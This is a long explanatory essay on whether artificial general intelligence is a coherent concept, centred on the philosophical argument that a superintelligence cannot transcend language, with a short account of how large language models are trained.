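# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent concept? The argument that a superintelligence cannot transcend language

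## AGI, superintelligence and what it means to call a concept incoherent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of interest. Several companies name AGI as their goal, and most public debate is about when they will reach it and how dangerous it would be.

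Before asking when AGI will arrive, one must answer the objection that the concept is incoherent. The argument is that if intelligence consists in reasoning with language, then an intelligence that transcends language is a contradiction in terms, like a square circle. Its parts come from different writers, and no single author has set out the whole. If the argument is sound, no experiment, test score or computing budget could bear on whether AGI will arrive.

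### Where the terms come from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

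Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language with ease, for the practical reason that its instructor could then teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought it very possible that natural languages, or something more like them than like formal logic, are essential to scientific imagination. He expected machines to far outdo people, and gave no sign of finding this hard to combine with his view of language.

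The phrase "artificial general intelligence" entered the literature twice. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the arms race that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints his definition among many others. The definition covers systems that equal or surpass the brain in "complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human intelligence at almost any stage of industrial or military work.

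Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says the term was popularised in 2007. Goertzel disliked the established alternative, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI", because it implied that all other AI was weak and because the philosopher John Searle already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the common element that psychologists infer from people's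 scores on different mental tests.

Doubts about whether "AGI" names anything definite go back to Goertzel, who did most to spread the term but was never much attached to it. He concedes that no real system will be totally general, and he thinks nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means outside some very abstract mathematics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect far smarter than even the most gifted people at almost everything, from dealing with others and showing good judgement to doing original science. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, noting that nobody can hold a real-time conversation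 with the scientific community.

His 2014 book on the subject relaxed that exclusion and distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A simulated brain running at ten thousand times the normal rate would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
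- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system. It does best at work that divides into parts.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees or elephants.

The difference matters for any argument about language. A speed superintelligence could do all its thinking in English, and so could the members of a collective one, who would need a shared language to work together. Only the quality form suggests an intellect that leaves language behind. To illustrate this form, Bostrom suggests that humans might have been just another species of ape without the brain structures that support complex language, and that new structures with a comparable advantage would make people superintelligent. The analogy is fairly weak,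 because even if language was an enormous step, it doesn't follow that another step of the same kind is possible.

### How developers make a large language model

The present dispute centres on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, on tasks with feedback. Part of the case against AGI rests on the fact that these systems derive from human language, so it helps to know which parts of their training involve language.

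Developers start by collecting a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and splitting it into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each token has a number and comes from a fixed list that may have a hundred thousand entries or more. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, are adjustable numbers.

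Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the right token. For the last word of "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty is about 0.5 if the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats across the whole collection. To write, the finished model computes the probabilities, a program picks a token based on them and adds it to the text, and the steps repeat.

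According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, the network gradually forms its own abstract features and relations among them, which let it interpret new inputs. Nobody tells it what a capital is. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training data often includes pictures and audio as well as text, so "language model" is now a slightly misleading name.

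In post-training, the next stage, developers may train the model further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it depends instead on whether the answer is correct, which suits mathematics and computer code. The feedback then no longer comes from resemblance to anything a person wrote, but from a check such as whether a program passes its tests.

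Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered directly proposed a sugar cube and then gave a strained justification. A reasoning model worked through pencils, coffee beans and candles in writing before choosing the coffee bean.

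People can read such chains because they consist of tokens. But the model computes each token through many layers of numbers, and it works whether or not anyone can put those numbers into words. So even someone who knows exactly how such a system operates has no quick answer to whether it "reasons in language".

### Four complaints that share a word

People who call AGI incoherent may be making any of four complaints, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Strictly, an incoherent concept contradicts itself. The other three uses of the word are looser and easier to deal with first.

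One is vagueness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing enough grains doesn't, and no particular grain marks the border. A critic can easily show that "AGI" is vague in this way by finding borderline systems on which people who agree about all the facts still disagree about the label. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about "human-level intelligence", which it argues fails to define a "coherent theoretical property". People differ widely in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has fixed which tasks count or what resources may be used. "Coherent" here means well-defined. The phrase contains no contradiction, and specifying the people, tasks and conditions would fix most of the problem.

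Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that rival definitions measure different things, so the same system can be AGI under one and not under another, and further evidence of what it can do may never settle the dispute. This problem is closer to ambiguity than to vagueness, but the remedy is again to choose a definition and state it. Neither ambiguity nor vagueness makes a thing impossible. A million grains make a heap even though "heap" is vague, and a machine that outdid every living person at every intellectual task would count as AGI under almost any definition.

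Another complaint is that the term groups together abilities that have no underlying unity. Superman flies, sees through walls and bends steel, and "superpower" covers all of these, but there is no single thing called superpower that he has a lot of. "General intelligence" may be a similar term, and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a complaint along these lines in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. To prove it, a critic would have to show that skill at one of the abilities does little to cause or predict skill at the rest. A common cause behind the abilities would refute the complaint. The g factor is the obvious candidate in people, though a pattern across human test-takers need not hold for machines.

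Even if the critic is right about this, a machine could still acquire the abilities separately, like Superman's powers, and so meet the definition of AGI. But we would have to give up the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing until it reaches superintelligence.

Another objection is that a machine is physically impossible. A wheel that turns forever and drives a mill can be described without contradiction, but the laws of thermodynamics forbid it. Anyone making this objection must identify a law of nature and show that the machine would break it. A working machine would refute the objection, and so would a revision of the law.

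Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, says that no machine, however intelligent, can transcend the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of step-by-step calculation. The argument for the second limit starts from quantum mechanics, which, as far as anyone knows, governs everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough time. So no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. This conclusion depends on the physics being right, and Fox presents it with high confidence but not as a mathematical proof.

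None of this is an argument against AGI. Brains are physical systems with human-level intelligence, so the laws of nature allow at least that much. How far they allow a machine to exceed that level is a separate, open question.

Self-contradiction is a more serious charge than any of these, and it requires a different sort of proof. The contradiction in "square circle" is obvious, but the one in "the largest prime number" takes an argument to find. Euclid's proof shows that if we multiply together all the primes up to the supposed largest and add one, the result must have a prime factor that is not among them. A critic who says AGI is self-contradictory needs a derivation of that kind, which starts from the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" and arrives at both a statement and its denial. Every premise has to be true by logic or by the meaning of words. If one premise rests on observation,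 for instance of how human brains happen to work, then new observations can overturn it, and experiments bear on the question.

The claim that AGI is incoherent should be easier to refute than to prove. One consistent description of an AGI would refute it, and so would an actual AGI, since whatever exists is possible. But a convinced critic can reply that the system isn't really intelligent, or that it hasn't really transcended anything, just as a geometer shown an alleged square circle would say that it either isn't square or isn't a circle. The dispute then returns to the critic's premises, and a defender may deny that they are part of the term's meaning. The early definitions give that defence some support. Gubrud wrote of surpassing the brain in complexity and speed, and Bostrom of being smarter in practically every field. Neither definition mentions language, so a critic who finds a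 contradiction there must first argue that intelligence is fundamentally reasoning with language, and that exceeding human intelligence means going beyond human language.

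## The argument that an intelligence cannot transcend its own language

In numbered steps, the argument is this:

1. General intelligence consists in reasoning with language.
2. An AGI, or at least a superintelligence, is by definition an intelligence that transcends reasoning with language.
3. Whatever lacks the thing that intelligence consists in is not an intelligence.
4. So an AGI, or at least a superintelligence, would be an intelligence that is not an intelligence.

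The steps come from several authors, and none of them seems to have published the whole argument in one place.

To check whether it is valid, let $Ix$ mean that $x$ is an intelligence, $Lx$ that $x$ reasons with language, $Tx$ that $x$ transcends reasoning with language, and $Ax$ that $x$ is an AGI. Premises 1 and 3 together amount to $\neg Lx \rightarrow \neg Ix$: whatever does not reason with language is not an intelligence. Premise 2 is $Ax \rightarrow (Ix \wedge Tx)$. The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because nothing connects $T$ with $L$. The argument needs one more step, which is easy to miss:

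$$Tx \rightarrow \neg Lx$$

The added step is that whatever transcends reasoning with language does not reason with language. Suppose that some $a$ is an AGI. By premise 2, $a$ is an intelligence and transcends reasoning with language. By the added step, $a$ does not reason with language, so by premises 1 and 3 it is not an intelligence. This is a contradiction, so no such $a$ can exist. The argument is valid as long as each word keeps the same meaning throughout. But for AGI to be incoherent in the strict sense, every premise must also be true by definition.

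Words tend to change their meaning in the added step. For example, one could argue that sprinting consists in running, and that a super-sprinter by definition transcends running as we know it, so a super-sprinter is a sprinter who does not run. That conclusion is false, because a person who runs faster than anyone ever has is still running.

"Consists in" also has two readings. It may mean that intelligence requires reasoning in language, or that intelligence is nothing more than reasoning in language. The argument needs only the first, weaker reading, and the stronger one doesn't help it much. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) argues that an AI could sustain an intelligence explosion only if it had a faculty for concepts and language much like the human one. He presents this as a minimum, and allows that the AI may have other faculties that are better at other things.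 Such a machine would go beyond language by having these other faculties as well. On the stronger reading, a critic could say that they aren't part of its intelligence, but the machine would still be an intelligence because it reasons in language.

### Who holds which part

The closest thing in print to a numbered version comes from an opponent. The philosopher David Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets out a position he calls anthropologically bounded posthumanism. Posthumans, in his usage, are descendants of present humans that technology has made nonhuman, and "descendants" includes machines. The argument has five premises:

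1. A single set of constraints on thought and action binds every agent.
2. An agent that is aware of being one can work out that the constraints bind every other agent too.
3. Humans are aware of being agents.
4. So humans can work out that the constraints bind every agent.
5. Any posthumans would be agents as well.

Humans can therefore infer, before meeting any posthumans, that posthumans would satisfy the same constraints. (The fourth premise follows from the three before it.) Roden thinks the philosopher Daryl Wennemann assumes something similar. For Wennemann, an agent is a being that can justify its actions by reasons and shared norms. If so, even a robot with a strange body and habits would have to be social, and arguably use language, to be an agent.

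This argument limits what posthumans could be like but does not rule them out. To argue from it that superintelligence is incoherent, a critic must add that reasoning with language is one of the constraints and that a superintelligence would by definition break it. Roden himself rejects the argument and treats the nature of posthuman agents as an empirical question.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani makes the first of these additions but not the second. In *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, a chapter excerpt on the site of his publisher, Urbanomic, he writes that the realization of general intelligence "is constituted by the realization of language". He has also dismissed the idea of an unbounded posthuman intelligence as a myth. But according to the review *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, his book presents AGI as reason that transcends its biological origins.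 He finds AGI coherent because he expects it to use language.

A different version of premise 1 draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that we are always already at home in language. A 2024 post on Oxford University Press's blog follows him in arguing that people can think only on the basis of linguistic traditions. According to the post, we could conceive of computers attaining human understanding only by radically redefining "understanding". On this view, a machine fails to be intelligent because it was never at home in language, not because it goes beyond language.

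Other well-known attacks on AGI don't support the argument, even when they sound similar. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is impossible, not merely distant. They reason that computers execute algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being in a natural and social environment. Their objection is that we can't know the workings of such a system, not that the workings would be uncomputable if we knew them. An exact simulation of a brain would need the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, as well as the environment, because the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with it. If they are right, nobody can build an AGI, but the description of one contains no contradiction.

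*What Russell's Paradox Can Tell Us About Human Level* calls "human-level intelligence" an incoherent concept and compares it to the set of all sets. But the comparison rests on human intelligence being open-ended and impossible to specify fully. Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from a definition, whereas the essay points to the lack of a definition, which makes the concept vague rather than contradictory.

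Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, starts from nearly the opposite premise. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* reports his argument that language is not the same as intelligence, which is a problem for companies that hope to reach AGI with language models. A sceptic could accept both his argument and premise 1 only by holding that language is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, so anyone who thinks intelligence can exist without language has to choose between them.

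### What "transcend" and "language" can mean

"Transcending language" could mean exceeding ordinary reasoning in degree, doing without language, or reaching what language cannot express. "Language" may mean natural languages, such as English or Swahili, or any public system of concepts, including algebra and computer code. These meanings combine in six ways. The table assumes premise 1, and within each column "language" has the same meaning in every premise.

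| To transcend language is to... | Natural languages | Any public system of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| exceed in degree | No contradiction. Example: a faster and better reasoner in English | No contradiction. Example: a machine that proves far more than people can in ordinary mathematical notation |
| do without | Contradiction. Example: a solver that uses equations but no words | Contradiction. Example: a solver that uses no words and no shared concepts of any kind |
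| reach what language cannot express | No contradiction. Example: a thinker who needs a new notation | Contradiction only if every thought of an intelligence must be expressible. Example: a thinker of thoughts that nobody could ever state |

A machine that reasons in English, but faster than people, is easy to imagine because existing systems already work a little like this. *Building AGI* describes how a language model that reasons step by step uses its own written output as scaffolding for its next steps. Suppose a future model did this a thousand times faster than people think, made far fewer mistakes and could recall every paper in every library. It would surpass all human reasoning in language while still writing every step in plain English, and it might settle within hours questions that have occupied physicists for a century.

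Explanations too long or intricate for people to follow also belong in this row. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares people faced with a superintelligence to a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. No such automaton can check whether an arbitrarily long row of a's is followed by equally many b's, because it has too few states to keep count, but a machine with more memory can. The paper concludes that people will fail in practice to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations, but could in theory comprehend them given infinite time. A trillion-page proof, for example, would be too long for anyone to read, but it could still be written in a human language.

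Doing without language does lead to a contradiction, but how much that matters depends on which version of premise 1 the critic can defend. If intelligence requires a natural language, then a solver that works entirely in equations and cannot produce or understand a sentence of English isn't intelligent, even if it cures many diseases, which is hard to believe. The premise is more plausible if "language" is meant more broadly, but then equations are a language too, and the solver meets the requirement. The contradiction then affects only a solver with no shared concepts at all, one that turns measurements into actions without ever making a claim that anyone could dispute. A thermostat does that, and it isn't intelligent. Premise 1 implies that a system of the same sort would not be intelligent even if it could run a hospital, but a defender of AGI might question that.

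Some researchers want AI to rely less on language. *Persistent Homology as a Theory of Emergent Structure* (2025) describes a "post-linguistic intelligence". Unlike the solver without words, it would keep language as an interface, since people would still need to explain goals to it and demand justifications from it. Its internal computation, and its exchanges with other machines, would use richer structures that it never fully turned into words. Whether this system does without language depends on whether premise 1 is about a thinker's inner workings or about what it can do, such as make claims and defend them. If the premise is about inner workings, people don't satisfy it either, since nerve cells don't send one another sentences. If it is about abilities, the post-linguistic system may well satisfy it.

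The last row of the table is the hardest to assess. A thought that English cannot express may still be expressible in something else. Nobody in the fourteenth century could have stated Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but later mathematicians invented the notation needed to state them. So there is no contradiction in the natural-language cell, which only requires a thought that natural language cannot express. The other cell requires a thought that no public system of concepts could ever capture.

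One suggestion is that sentences always leave something out. *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026) points out that different internal states may yield the same linguistic description, so nobody could recover the state from the words. This is true, but information lost in one description need not be lost in all of them. "The patient has a fever" describes a temperature of 38.5 degrees as well as one of 39.5, and a longer sentence can distinguish the two.

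A better candidate is Immanuel Kant's hypothetical mind with "intellectual intuition", which Roden discusses in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010). On Kant's account, human minds receive sensations and organise them in space and time. This other mind would produce its objects by intuiting them, and so could know things as they are in themselves. Roden uses the example to defend the writer Vernor Vinge, who suggested that a superintelligent machine might have no awareness of itself as a lasting subject. Many later philosophers denied that minds like Kant's were possible, because they held that a thing is only an object for some possible subject. Roden, following Quentin Meillassoux, replies that if this were true, it would make no sense to say that subjects and language came into being in a universe that once had neither. He concludes that Vinge's speculation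 is conceptually coherent, whether or not anyone could build the machine.

That is good evidence that a mind very unlike ours involves no obvious contradiction, but it doesn't prove that such a mind is possible. Kant himself said that we cannot understand even the possibility of intellectual intuition, and "the largest prime number" contains no obvious contradiction either. Still, the critic needs a further premise, that every thought an intelligence has could be expressed in some public language. Without it, a being could have thoughts that nobody can express and still satisfy premise 1 by reasoning in language about everything else.

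### The principle that nothing surpasses its foundation

The argument may be tempting because of a more general principle, that nothing can surpass its own foundation. If intelligence rests on language, the principle implies that it cannot surpass language. But "surpass" is as ambiguous as "transcend". If it means "exceed", the principle has plenty of counterexamples, such as a house, which rises far above its foundation even though it would collapse without it.

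Software engineers can use a programming language to extend itself by bootstrapping a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. The first compiler for the language Rust was written in an older language, OCaml. Rust's developers then wrote another in Rust and used the first to compile it. Since then, each version has compiled its successor, and later versions accept programs that the early ones would have rejected. A critic can reply that the later compilers are faster and more convenient but still compute nothing that a Turing machine could not.

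Mathematics is a stronger case because it became different in kind from counting, not just faster. People began by matching fingers or pebbles to sheep. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor used the same idea of matching to prove that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are counting numbers. Given any endless list of decimals between 0 and 1, we can write a new decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on (avoiding 0 and 9, so that it isn't just another way of writing a number on the list). The new number is not on the list, so no list can be complete, which means the numbers between 0 and 1 can't be matched one to one with the counting numbers. In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, Wiltsche and Archer similarly write that language, maths, logic and code let structures of thought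 exist outside the organisms that produce them, where they take on a life of their own.

The critic can correctly object that Cantor transcended counting but not language, since his proof is a public argument that any student can check. This is a good answer to anyone who cites mathematics as a case of thought leaving language behind, but the critic still can't rely on the general principle. If mathematics can outgrow counting, the critic needs a special reason why intelligence can't outgrow language.

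Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher, compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can't remove all the planks at once, but over the years they may replace every one and end up with a much better ship. Negarestani thinks of the mind in a similar way. According to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), he holds that a mind can use the practice of giving and asking for reasons to revise structures it once took to be universal and necessary, but that it must keep language and social life. The critic can accept all of this, because a mind that revises itself this way still depends on language, just as the sailors still depend on the ship while they rebuild it.

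Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) seems to go further, using language to lead the reader beyond language. Near the end, Wittgenstein says that anyone who understands him will recognise his propositions as nonsensical and must discard them, as one throws away a ladder after climbing it. This would be a counterexample to the argument if the reader did get beyond language, but Wittgenstein doesn't describe what the reader would find there. He ends by saying that we must be silent about what we cannot speak of, and philosophers still disagree about whether he thought there was anything to be silent about. The critic can fairly claim that the example supports the argument, or at least that it doesn't count for either side.

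The critic's best general answer is that "foundation" can mean either what a thing came from or what it consists of. Things often outgrow their origins, but they can't lose what makes them the things they are. A jumper may be finer than any before it, for example, but it must still be made of yarn. This distinction is sensible, but the claim that language is to intelligence as yarn is to knitting just restates premise 1, so the principle about foundations adds no support to that premise.

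Critics who accept premise 1 also have a reason to give up the broader principle. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that genuine thought requires language, remarks in a passage that Roden quotes that nonlinguistic animals came before linguistic ones, which "did not arise by magic". If intelligence consists in reasoning with language, then it came from creatures that had neither language nor intelligence, so something has surpassed its foundation at least once.

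### Whether anyone defines AGI this way

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that it is a straw man, since few proponents define AGI as transcending language. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence don't mention it. Fox requires a superintelligence to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses nearly the same standard. These definitions concern degree, so they belong in the harmless first row of the table.

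Some definitions of general intelligence include language ability. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* quotes one that defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability across several domains, including language, mathematics, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. A system that had abandoned language would do badly by this definition. By Fox's definition, a superintelligence must be far better than any human at using language, if that counts as an intellectual domain.

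Jilk goes further and argues that the intelligence explosion Good predicted would, in practice, require language. To improve itself without human help, a machine would need the knowledge in human books, diagrams and tools, not just equations. The speed of light appears in many equations, but to use it the machine must know what light is, recognise it in the sun, in lightning and in reflections, and understand the instruments that measure it. Each of these involves further concepts. A machine that couldn't grasp human words and concepts would therefore have to rediscover a large part of human knowledge. Jilk thinks language may also be part of what superintelligence is, but he doesn't claim that it is. His argument is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that enthusiasts for superintelligence must want to leave language behind.

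The critic replies that we should look at how proponents talk as well as how they define their terms. They talk of thoughts that humans could never conceive. Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the rise of humankind. Roden explains that, on this analogy, we could no more expect to understand such a being than we could expect a rat to understand justice, number theory or public transportation. Some authors make this idea part of their theory. *Emergence of Superintelligence* describes a stage at which a mind stops thinking mainly in symbols and works directly in a high-dimensional space of internal states. The paper treats language as an interface for communicating with agents that can process only symbols, not as the medium of understanding.

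The straw-man objection isn't right about everyone, because some proponents do mean what the critic says they mean. The clearest case is the British philosopher Nick Land, who certainly does. Le describes Land's early work as predicting an artificial superintelligence that completely exceeds our comprehension. Land has since argued that even if language holds a privileged place among forms of intelligence, nothing guarantees that it will keep it. His example is the digital currency Bitcoin, whose network verifies payments automatically, without anyone needing to give or ask for reasons. Le thinks this answers Negarestani, because it shows that reasoning in language is only one kind of intelligent system among others. But Bitcoin is a weak example of general intelligence, because it settles a single kind of question, by rules that people wrote and debated.

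The reply applies only to what some writers expect of superintelligence. It proves nothing about human-level AGI, because a machine that merely matched people could reason in the same languages as people, and nobody need attribute inconceivable thoughts to it. Even for superintelligence, a writer who adds a contradictory claim to a consistent definition is mistaken about superintelligence, but the definition remains consistent.

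The phrase "thoughts humans could never conceive" is not clearly contradictory either. It may refer to thoughts that are too long or complicated for us, which is again a difference of degree. The comparison with rats doesn't support the critic's argument, because number theory is beyond a rat's grasp but can still be expressed in language, as it is in textbooks. If the analogy holds, a superintelligence would have a richer language than ours, in which it could express thoughts, perhaps to others of its kind, that we could not express in our own.

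To find a contradiction even here, the critic must argue that a language we could never interpret would not be a language, or that we could have no grounds for calling its users intelligent. This is the recognition claim, that nothing could count as intelligent if we could never interpret it in our own language. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known arguments for a view of this sort. Without the recognition claim, the critic can show only that we might be unable to understand a superintelligence.

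The constitutive claim, that using language is part of what general intelligence is, matters even more, because premise 1 is a version of it and no contradiction follows without it. A critic who can't establish either claim may fall back on the origin claim, that a system made from human language cannot exceed what that language contains. This claim applies the principle about foundations to one case, and it would need evidence about how such systems learn. It would also show at most that superintelligence can't be built in a particular way, not that the concept is contradictory.

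## The case that general intelligence is made of language

The constitutive claim gets only weak support from the fact that people often talk to themselves while they think, since this may be only a habit. The stronger case starts from the difference between a reaction and a judgement. A smoke alarm and a cook who shouts "the kitchen is on fire" both make a noise in response to the same thing, but the alarm only reacts, while the cook makes a judgement. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars, Robert Brandom and Donald Davidson argued, in different ways, that judgements like the cook's depend on mastery of a language. Reza Negarestani later drew on Sellars and Brandom to work out what an AGI would have to be.

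### From sensing red to judging that something is red

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars attacked what he called the myth of the given, the idea that the senses supply knowledge that depends on no other knowledge. Philosophers who wanted such a foundation tended to believe three things:

- Anyone who has a sensation of red thereby knows that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to have sensations.
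- Everybody has to learn how to know facts such as "this is red".

Three beliefs can't all be true: that sensations of red bring knowledge that something is red, that nobody has to learn to have sensations, and that people do have to learn to know that something is red. Sellars gave up the first. A newborn may have vivid sensations of red, but it needs the concept of red to know that something is red, and he thought that acquiring a concept meant learning to use a word.

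Sellars argued that even a report as modest as "it looks red to me" depends on other things the speaker knows. He told a story about John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John calls a tie green, then sees outdoors that it is blue. He gradually learns to say, under the lamps, that such a tie "looks green". He can say this only because he already knows what it is for a tie to be green, and in what light people can tell whether it is.

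If Sellars is right, a sensation can cause a belief but cannot justify it. *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan, 2019), a sympathetic review of Negarestani's book, quotes the philosopher Richard Rorty asking how anyone could think that the causes of a belief indicate what justification a person has for it. Justification takes place in what Sellars called the "space of reasons", where people make claims that others may ask them to defend.

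Brandom turned this into a theory of meaning. Someone who says "it is red" and means it takes on a commitment. The speaker may then add "it is coloured" but not "it is green", and a listener may ask how the speaker knows. A trained parrot may squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person, but it doesn't treat the squawk as a reason for anything or as ruling anything out. In Le's example of how such commitments change in conversation, one speaker calls something red and another points out that the red is mixed with blue. If the first speaker accepts this, the right word is now "purple", and different conclusions follow.

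One objection is that a state can exclude another without speech, as when a robot's red detector switches off its green detector whenever it fires. Brandom answers that the robot's wiring makes the combination impossible, whereas people can hold incompatible commitments, and often do, but *ought* not to. On his view, holding both is a mistake only where somebody keeps track of what a speaker has claimed and holds the speaker to it. That is a plausible account of how assertion works, but it is less obvious that the somebody must be another speaker rather than, for example, the same creature a moment later.

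### Davidson's argument from error

Davidson tried to show that it must be another speaker. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. In outline:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. To have that concept, it must grasp the possibility of error, the difference between how it takes things to be and how they are.
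3. It can grasp that difference only by interpreting what another speaker says.
4. So only creatures that interpret speech have beliefs.

Davidson supported the first premise with an example about surprise. Someone who is sure there is a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised. A loud bang might only startle him, but to be surprised he has to notice that his belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought a creature must be capable of surprise to have beliefs.

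Davidson also doubted that we can say what a speechless animal believes. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, nothing the dog does could settle whether it thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. Davidson allowed that talk of the dog's beliefs helps us predict what it will do, but noted that we might explain a heat-seeking missile in the same way.

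Davidson defended the third premise by arguing that two speakers can compare their reactions to the same thing. If one says "cow" and the other says "horse", at least one is wrong, and whether each is right depends on the animal in front of them. So they have a use for the idea of a world independent of both. A solitary creature's expectations may fail, but Davidson saw nothing that would give it the idea that it had been wrong.

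This is the weakest step, as Davidson knew. In "Rational Animals" he admitted that he could not show that communication is the only way to arrive at the idea of objective truth, but he had no idea how else a creature could do it. That is a respectable reason to hold the view, but it is not enough to derive a contradiction from the meaning of "intelligence". The first premise is also doubtful, because three-year-olds clearly have many beliefs even though they usually fail tests that require them to attribute a false belief to someone else. Evidence from animals and from people who have lost their language casts further doubt on the conclusion.

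### An automaton among speakers

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani asks what must be added to a simple machine to make it a general intelligence. His automaton starts with sensors, a memory and some built-in preferences, such as self-preservation, but no concepts. He borrows a scene from the opening of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Where we would see a monkey, a bush and a monolith, the automaton registers something grey and fuzzy that emerges from behind another fuzzy item, approaches a black pattern and makes a noise. According to Le, the automaton senses only where the items are and in what order its impressions came, which is enough for it to anticipate what comes next and respond.

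Negarestani then gives the automaton a device for making sounds and names it Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned to use an artificial language. He places it with two other automata, Sue and Matata, who already speak. They make a certain sound when the grey item moves behind the black pattern, and Kanzi learns to pair the sound with the event, which gives it a label for something it had previously only registered.

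Sue and Matata also see things from other positions. Suppose the monolith hides the monkey from Kanzi but not from Sue. Kanzi registers that the grey item is gone, and Sue reports that it is still there. Kanzi now has two accounts of one world for the first time, and can begin to distinguish how things seem from how they are. It also learns about things that are irrelevant to its preferences, because the others mention them.

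Labels alone do not make a language. Predators trigger an animal's alarm call, but the call does not indicate which predator is near or where it is. Kanzi has to break its continuous noise into separate sounds that mean nothing alone but can combine, so that one combination stands for the grey item and another for its position. It can then report that the item "was there" and "is now next to the monolith". Last, it learns the rules Brandom describes: what each claim commits it to, what the claim excludes, and when to withdraw it. Only then can Kanzi judge that something is true or false. Negarestani calls Kanzi at the earlier stages a CHILD, or "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree", an acronym borrowed from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg.

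The story explains Kanzi's intelligence by assuming that Sue and Matata were already general intelligences, which Negarestani himself calls a sleight of hand in the chapter excerpt from Urbanomic. Human teachers could take their place, but that would not explain how any language starts. He therefore describes automata that at first only make noises. Through repeated interaction, they settle on a small set of sounds that they can recombine. This explains the origin of the sounds better than the origin of the rules. *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a largely admiring review from Triple Ampersand, lists "How exactly do normative judgements emerge?" among the questions the book leaves open.

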